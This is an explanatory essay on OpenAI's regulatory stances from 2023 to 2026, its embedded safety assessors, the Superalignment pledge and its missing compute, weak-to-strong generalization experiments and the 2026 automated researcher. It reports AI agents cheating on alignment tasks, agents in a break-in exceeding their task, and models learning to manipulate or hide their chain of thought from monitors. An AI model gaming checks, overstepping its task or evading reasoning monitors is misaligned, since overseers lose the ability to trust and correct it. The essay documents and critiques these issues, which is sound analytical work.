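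Capture can also begin with hiring. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed. Altman said he loved his current job and, at Kennedy's invitation, offered to recommend people who would be qualified. In 2023, many of the people who understood these models worked for the companies or knew them well, which is a reason to take the objection seriously even if Altman was entirely sincere, as Marcus said he was.

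Hawley preferred to give people harmed by AI a new federal right to sue the companies. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade and that existing law has gaps, for instance on mass-produced misinformation. Hawley thought the threat of a $100 billion judgment would work faster. That might be true for harms a company can pay for, but a lawsuit would come too late for the risks that most concerned OpenAI in its May post. A right to sue could therefore accompany a licence but not really replace it.

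IBM disagreed with OpenAI about what to regulate. Montgomery asked Congress for "precision regulation", or rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. The riskiest uses would face the strictest rules, companies would have to assess their impact, and people would have a right to know when they were dealing with a machine. She saw no need for a new agency, since existing regulators could act at once. A bank that discriminates in lending, for example, is already responsible for it, whether a person or a program made the decision.

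Regulating AI by its use is a good approach for lending or hiring. But as Hirono pointed out, the same general-purpose model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so its maker can't assign it to a risk category in advance. Rules about use would also not have covered the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still testing the models and had no customers using them. Montgomery herself conceded to Graham that some tools should "potentially" need a licence, and she agreed with Senator Cory Booker that one could imagine the need for a specialised agency.

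Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, had a more practical doubt. Congress could create ten new agencies, he said, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them". He could think of five failures for every success in regulation, and he said this was true of the IAEA, the agency OpenAI wanted to use as a model. None of the witnesses really answered him. The independent auditors Altman proposed might supply some of the missing expertise, but they could see only as much as the company, or a law, allowed.

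### What OpenAI did when laws were on the table

OpenAI had been making a different case in Europe. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied EU officials to soften the AI Act, and published a paper OpenAI had sent them in September 2022. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could put it to high-risk uses. This is close to the position Montgomery, but not Altman, defended. On 24 May 2023, two days after *Governance of superintelligence* came out, Altman said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the law. He took this back within days, saying the company had no plans to leave.

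The two positions are compatible, but only just. OpenAI wanted strict rules for future systems and light ones for existing products, and the European law applied to existing products. A better test of OpenAI's support for strict rules would be a bill that exempted GPT-4 and covered only its stronger successors.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and hire an independent auditor every year. They would not have needed a licence, so the bill was less strict than what Altman had proposed to Kennedy. OpenAI opposed it. In an August 2024 letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that such rules should come from the federal government,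 and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised a single provision, and that the bill covered any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

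Kwon's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's 2023 request for a federal agency. But on 8 May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate to testify before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked what would happen if America adopted a heavy-handed European system of prior approval, and Altman said it would be "disastrous".

This was a reversal, although Cruz had asked a loaded question and one can favour licences while opposing a clumsy version of them. In 2023 Altman had asked for tests that a model must pass before release and an agency that could put a developer out of business, which amounts to prior approval. His reason in 2025 was competition with China, which he had also raised in 2023 when he told Welch that one danger of an agency was slowing American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress". By 2025 he gave that concern more weight, at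 a time when the new administration was also much less interested in regulating AI.

In 2025 Brockman used his own money to help fund Leading the Future, a political action committee that campaigned against a patchwork of state AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which imposes safety requirements on the largest AI developers.

OpenAI moved back towards regulation in 2026. Its chief global affairs officer set out the new position on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI wanted Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based" safety rules before it adjourned, with common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. Until then it would support state laws. Lehane counted the RAISE Act among those it had supported, and endorsed four more California bills, including one to designate qualified organisations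 to assess AI risks and one to set standards for AI auditors. OpenAI had not endorsed some of the four before, and Lehane wrote that it had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities". All four had already passed the legislature and needed only the governor's signature, so OpenAI risked little by endorsing them.

As in 2023, OpenAI wanted independent assessment and rules that depend on capability and apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, not to start-ups and small developers. But Lehane did not ask for a licence, or for an agency that could withdraw one. Internationally, he asked for "compatible" standards, including on when development should slow or stop, which would be much weaker than an authority with inspectors. Altman and Brockman's November 2026 proposal for agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people clearly resembles the earlier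 idea of a yearly cap on capability.

### The embedded assessors

Of the measures it requested, OpenAI has done the most to carry out independent audits without a law requiring them. Altman told the Senate that before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test whether the model could carry out certain actions autonomously. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside testing as a regular part of the company's work by November 2025. But outsiders who test a finished model learn little about how the company trained it or what happened inside the company beforehand.

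After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and on 12 September 2026 Altman promised the same. Ten days later OpenAI published the principles it wanted assessors to follow. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that these included giving OpenAI time to fix problems before anyone made them public.

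OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center team that had tested GPT-4. The assessors publish their own findings, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. They are to examine training, evaluations and internal use, and assess whether anyone could detect such plans in a model's reasoning. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes Apollo's right to explain publicly what limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower, six-week review of how well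 OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

This is less than an employee gets. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That is a serious restriction, because an employee worried about safety may not want the company to know who raised the concern. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

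Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme as valuable, voluntary work with credible partners, but judged that it did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI said it fulfilled a different set of commitments, the White House Accord, and did not mention what Altman had promised in September. He seems right both that the programme is valuable and that it falls short of the pledge. A pilot can grow, and six people inside the company for four months will see far more than the testers of GPT-4 did.

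The larger difference from 2023 is in the consequences of a bad report. Under Altman's proposal to Kennedy, experts would have told a government agency whether a model met the standards, and a developer that failed could have lost its licence. The United States had no such licence in 2026. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that such work "may not amount to much" if its findings have little influence on development decisions, and OpenAI still makes those decisions itself.

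## The promise to solve superintelligence alignment in four years

Auditors can certify a model as safe only if someone knows how to make a safe model and how to recognise one. OpenAI said in July 2023 that it had no method for doing this with AI much smarter than people, and it gave itself four years to find one.

### What OpenAI promised

On 5 July OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment, led jointly by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Its goal was "to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in a podcast interview that month, AXRP's *24* (2023). He and Sutskever thought superintelligence could arrive this decade, and Leike wrote on Twitter that he would rather solve alignment too soon than too late.

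The company pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The words "to date" make this a fixed amount. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold in those four years, the pledge would equal 2% of the new total. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, noticed the wording but still thought the amount was far larger than anyone had expected. Leike said the pledge was probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research up to then.

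Leike and Sutskever called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and wrote that "we're not guaranteed to succeed". In a footnote they said success would involve "evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community" that the problem is solved. This standard is demanding because the team would have to convince outsiders, many of whom doubted the whole approach. If the team could not reach a very high level of confidence, it hoped its findings would let OpenAI and others "plan appropriately".

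OpenAI did not say in the announcement that it would stop building stronger models if the team failed. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller asked for a binding commitment to abandon capabilities research if four years passed without a solution, and called the safety talk empty without one. Mowshowitz thought such a commitment was implied, since a company that sets up a team to align superintelligence presumably won't build it before the team succeeds. He was more worried that OpenAI would wrongly persuade itself that the team had succeeded, and then build it.

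### The problem and the plan

OpenAI aligned ChatGPT mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare several answers to the same request and pick the best one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, no person can tell whether it is safe to run, so the feedback rewards whatever looks good. Leike and Sutskever wrote that the method "will not scale to superintelligence". They added in a footnote that a future model might also detect the supervision and undermine it.

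Their answer was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of compute, and use it to align stronger systems step by step. The researcher itself would have to be aligned first, and the team had a procedure for that:

1. **Train it with help from other AI.** One model might point out flaws in another's work, so that people can judge tasks they could not judge unaided. The team would also study how a model carries over what it learned on tasks people can judge to tasks they can't.
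2. **Check the result.** Automated searches would look for bad behaviour, and automated interpretability would look for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
3. **Test the whole process.** The team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them, much as a hospital laboratory checks its equipment on samples it knows to be infected.

The last step is sensible, but it can only show that the methods catch the kinds of misalignment somebody thought to create. Mowshowitz objected that the dangerous kinds are the ones nobody anticipated, in systems smarter than whatever is checking them.

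### Trusting the first researcher

Mowshowitz objected mainly to the automated researcher. He argued that alignment research draws on general skills and knowledge, so a machine that does it as well as a person is more or less an AGI, and could equally well work on making AI more powerful. The plan to align superintelligence therefore requires someone to build and align an AGI first. Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, summarised the plan as "build AGI in 4 years and then tell it to solve alignment". Mowshowitz also expected flaws to accumulate if system A aligns B, B aligns C and C aligns D, a process he called "at best a large game of telephone".

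Leike answered this kind of doubt in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, published as *Jan Leike on OpenAI's massive push to make superintelligence safe*. When asked how to align a system vastly smarter than people, he said he didn't know and didn't think anyone did. But he thought people only had to align the next generation, "GPT-N+1", which was "a substantially easier problem". He argued that if human researchers could do that, a virtual researcher as clever as they are should be able to do it too. Once humans had aligned the virtual researcher, it could align its successor, and so on up to superintelligence.

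This is an argument by induction, which works only if every step holds. If each generation has a 95% chance of aligning the next one well enough, the chance that ten steps in a row succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Leike accepted that at each step researchers must be confident that the new model is aligned enough to use for alignment research. His disagreement with Mowshowitz was about whether anyone could justify that confidence.

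Leike thought they could, because judging work is usually easier than doing it, just as choosing a good smartphone is much easier than building one. Mowshowitz replied that this fails in the cases that matter. Judging a chess position takes nearly as much skill as playing it. In Leike's own example from research, reviewers agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. In the other 23%, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so at least 11.5% of all verdicts are wrong. An AI trying to deceive its overseers would do so where their judgement was worst.

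Leike conceded much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that a system might write an alignment paper with flaws that its readers miss, and could nudge them towards techniques that don't work. He therefore rejected the common reading of the announcement, saying, "We're not trying to train a system that's really good at ML research." He said such systems were coming whether or not OpenAI built them, and his team's job was to make one trustworthy enough to use. Paul Christiano, who had worked with Leike on learning from human feedback, took a position between the two. He thought it very plausible that people could get huge amounts of research out of AI before it posed a significant risk of taking over, but expected that methods such as having AIs debate each other would eventually need major new ideas.

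### The weak-to-strong experiment

The team published its best-known result in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), five months after the announcement. No superhuman model existed yet, so to study how people might supervise one, the team used a small language model in place of the people and a large one in place of the superhuman model.

They first trained the small model, the supervisor, on a task with correct answers. It then labelled new examples, with many mistakes, and the large model trained on those labels. For comparison, the team trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, which showed the best it could do. The "performance gap recovered" (PGR) says how far the student got from the supervisor's level towards that ceiling:

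PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that only copied its supervisor, mistakes included, would score 60% and have a PGR of 0. It is not obvious that a student should do better than that, since all the answers it is trained on come from the supervisor. The hope was that the large model already understood the task from its earlier training, and that the poor labels would be enough to show it which task people wanted done.

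The students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different margins:

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks, on subjects from ethics to common sense | About 25% with the smallest supervisor and largest student; often above 50% with better supervisors | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers: nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors; above 40% when the two models were close in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
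| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations, without the ratings: 10 to 20 points more |

In the example above, the improvement on language benchmarks would take the student from 67.5% to about 84%. The method adds a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's own predictions when they differ from the supervisor's. This makes the student less likely to learn the supervisor's mistakes. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the company's summary for the public, led with this success, reporting that GPT-4 had performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 when trained with a GPT-2-level supervisor.

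The other two tasks, chess and predicting preferences, are more relevant to the plan. The chess experiment with intermediate models is a small version of Leike's induction, in which each model trains a slightly stronger one. This method worked for chess, but brought only small gains on the language tasks and none on predicting preferences. Reward models predict preferences, so the results were worst on the task closest to how OpenAI aligned its products. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain human supervision would not be enough for superhuman models.

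They also gave two reasons why even these results might be too optimistic. Future models will be very good at predicting what people would say, so human mistakes may be easier for them to copy than a small model's mistakes were for the students. And the large model's training data included a lot of human writing about tasks like these, whereas nobody has written down superhuman knowledge for a model to train on.

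Later experiments had mixed results. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried several ways to improve on plain training, but only a version of the confidence method showed possible signs of helping consistently. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described having AI work on the problem. Two human researchers spent seven days on it and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small open models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for another five days at a cost of about $18,000, recovered 97%.

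This was close to what Leike and Sutskever had imagined, an automated researcher that worked on alignment and did much better than people. The best method also carried over to mathematics (94%) and partly to code (47%). But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The agents also had a server that scored each idea against the correct answers, an advantage that nobody overseeing a superintelligence would have.

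Some of the agents also cheated. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it told the student to pick that answer and ignore the teacher. On the coding task, an agent ran the code to see whether it worked. Anthropic's staff caught these tricks and disqualified the results. That is reassuring about Claude Opus 4.6, but it supports Mowshowitz's point that people must be able to check the researcher before relying on the research. Anthropic has since had Claude train models by itself to reduce common failures such as deception and flattery, which it measures with public benchmarks.

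### The missing compute

Most of this work appeared after OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team. Sutskever and Leike left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the team's roughly 25 remaining members to other groups.

Days later, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to the promised compute, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. The team's compute came from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and executives routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. One source said nobody had ever settled how to count the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of the compute every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first with most of it in the fourth year.

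OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. His sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman as chief executive, Altman returned within days, and the team lost its most influential advocate. Another said the problem had existed from the start.

Leike gave his reasons publicly, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and sometimes struggled for compute. Altman and Greg Brockman thanked him and agreed that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work. But they described a different approach, with more emphasis on testing models in development and less on theories about future ones. In September, William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, supported Leike's account before the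 Senate. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful".

That summer five senators had asked in a letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, whether OpenAI would keep its promise and what steps it was taking. Jason Kwon replied for the company that it would continue to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research over several years, according to NDTV. He also wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just in one team.

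Kwon was partly right. In the announcement, OpenAI pledged the compute to solving superintelligence alignment and said that many teams would contribute. But it expressly separated that problem from its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT, so counting all safety research towards the 20% makes the promise much easier to keep. The pledge, read literally, gives OpenAI until July 2027 to spend the compute, so nobody can yet prove that it broke its word. Refusing chips to the team it had called its "chief basic research bet" is much harder to defend.

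The work continued in several places. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over alignment research at OpenAI, then left for Anthropic in August 2024. Leike had already gone there to continue the same work, including weak-to-strong training and automated alignment research. Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence.

### The automated researcher of 2026

OpenAI returned to the idea of an automated researcher in autumn 2025. On a livestream, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that AI would be able to do research at the level of an intern by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028, The Information reported.

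On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were putting in 3.1 working days for every day a human researcher worked. People still chose what to study and which results to pursue, and they intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

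OpenAI's next goal is an automated researcher that works under human supervision on "deep learning and alignment". OpenAI pointed out that such a system could also be a safety or alignment researcher. Pachocki (2026) described the plan in similar terms the same day in *An Alien Mind*. In what is recognisably Leike's induction, OpenAI would build the researcher and then work with it on alignment, improving both in turn.

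The purpose of the automated researcher has changed since 2023. Leike said then that his team was not trying to build a good machine-learning researcher, only to make one trustworthy once it existed. OpenAI is now building one, partly because Pachocki believes that self-improving AI is the only way to stay at the frontier. Mowshowitz had worried that the 2023 plan was capabilities research in disguise, and in 2026 OpenAI openly pursues both capabilities and alignment research with the same system.

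In 2023 OpenAI set a deadline of July 2027 for solving alignment, and the automated researcher was a step toward that goal. OpenAI now has no date for solving alignment. Its date for the researcher is March 2028, eight months after the original alignment deadline.

OpenAI has made some progress on alignment. Pachocki wrote that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But he still regarded generalisation, the subject of the 2023 experiment, as the fundamental difficulty, because a model that behaves well in training may not behave well in new situations. In the Hugging Face break-in, for instance, the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but went well beyond their task. He saw no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and thought researchers were unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI to help them.

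Because OpenAI cannot predict how its models will behave, it depends on monitoring them. Its main method is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what a model writes there, so that the model has no direct reason to hide its intentions. Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. The possibility that models could undermine supervision, which Leike and Sutskever raised as speculation in a 2023 footnote, is now much closer to a practical problem.

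Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, noted that OpenAI described in one post how fast its research was speeding up, while its chief scientist, Pachocki, hoped in another that the industry would slow down. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself and remains aligned. Pachocki went further and wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".
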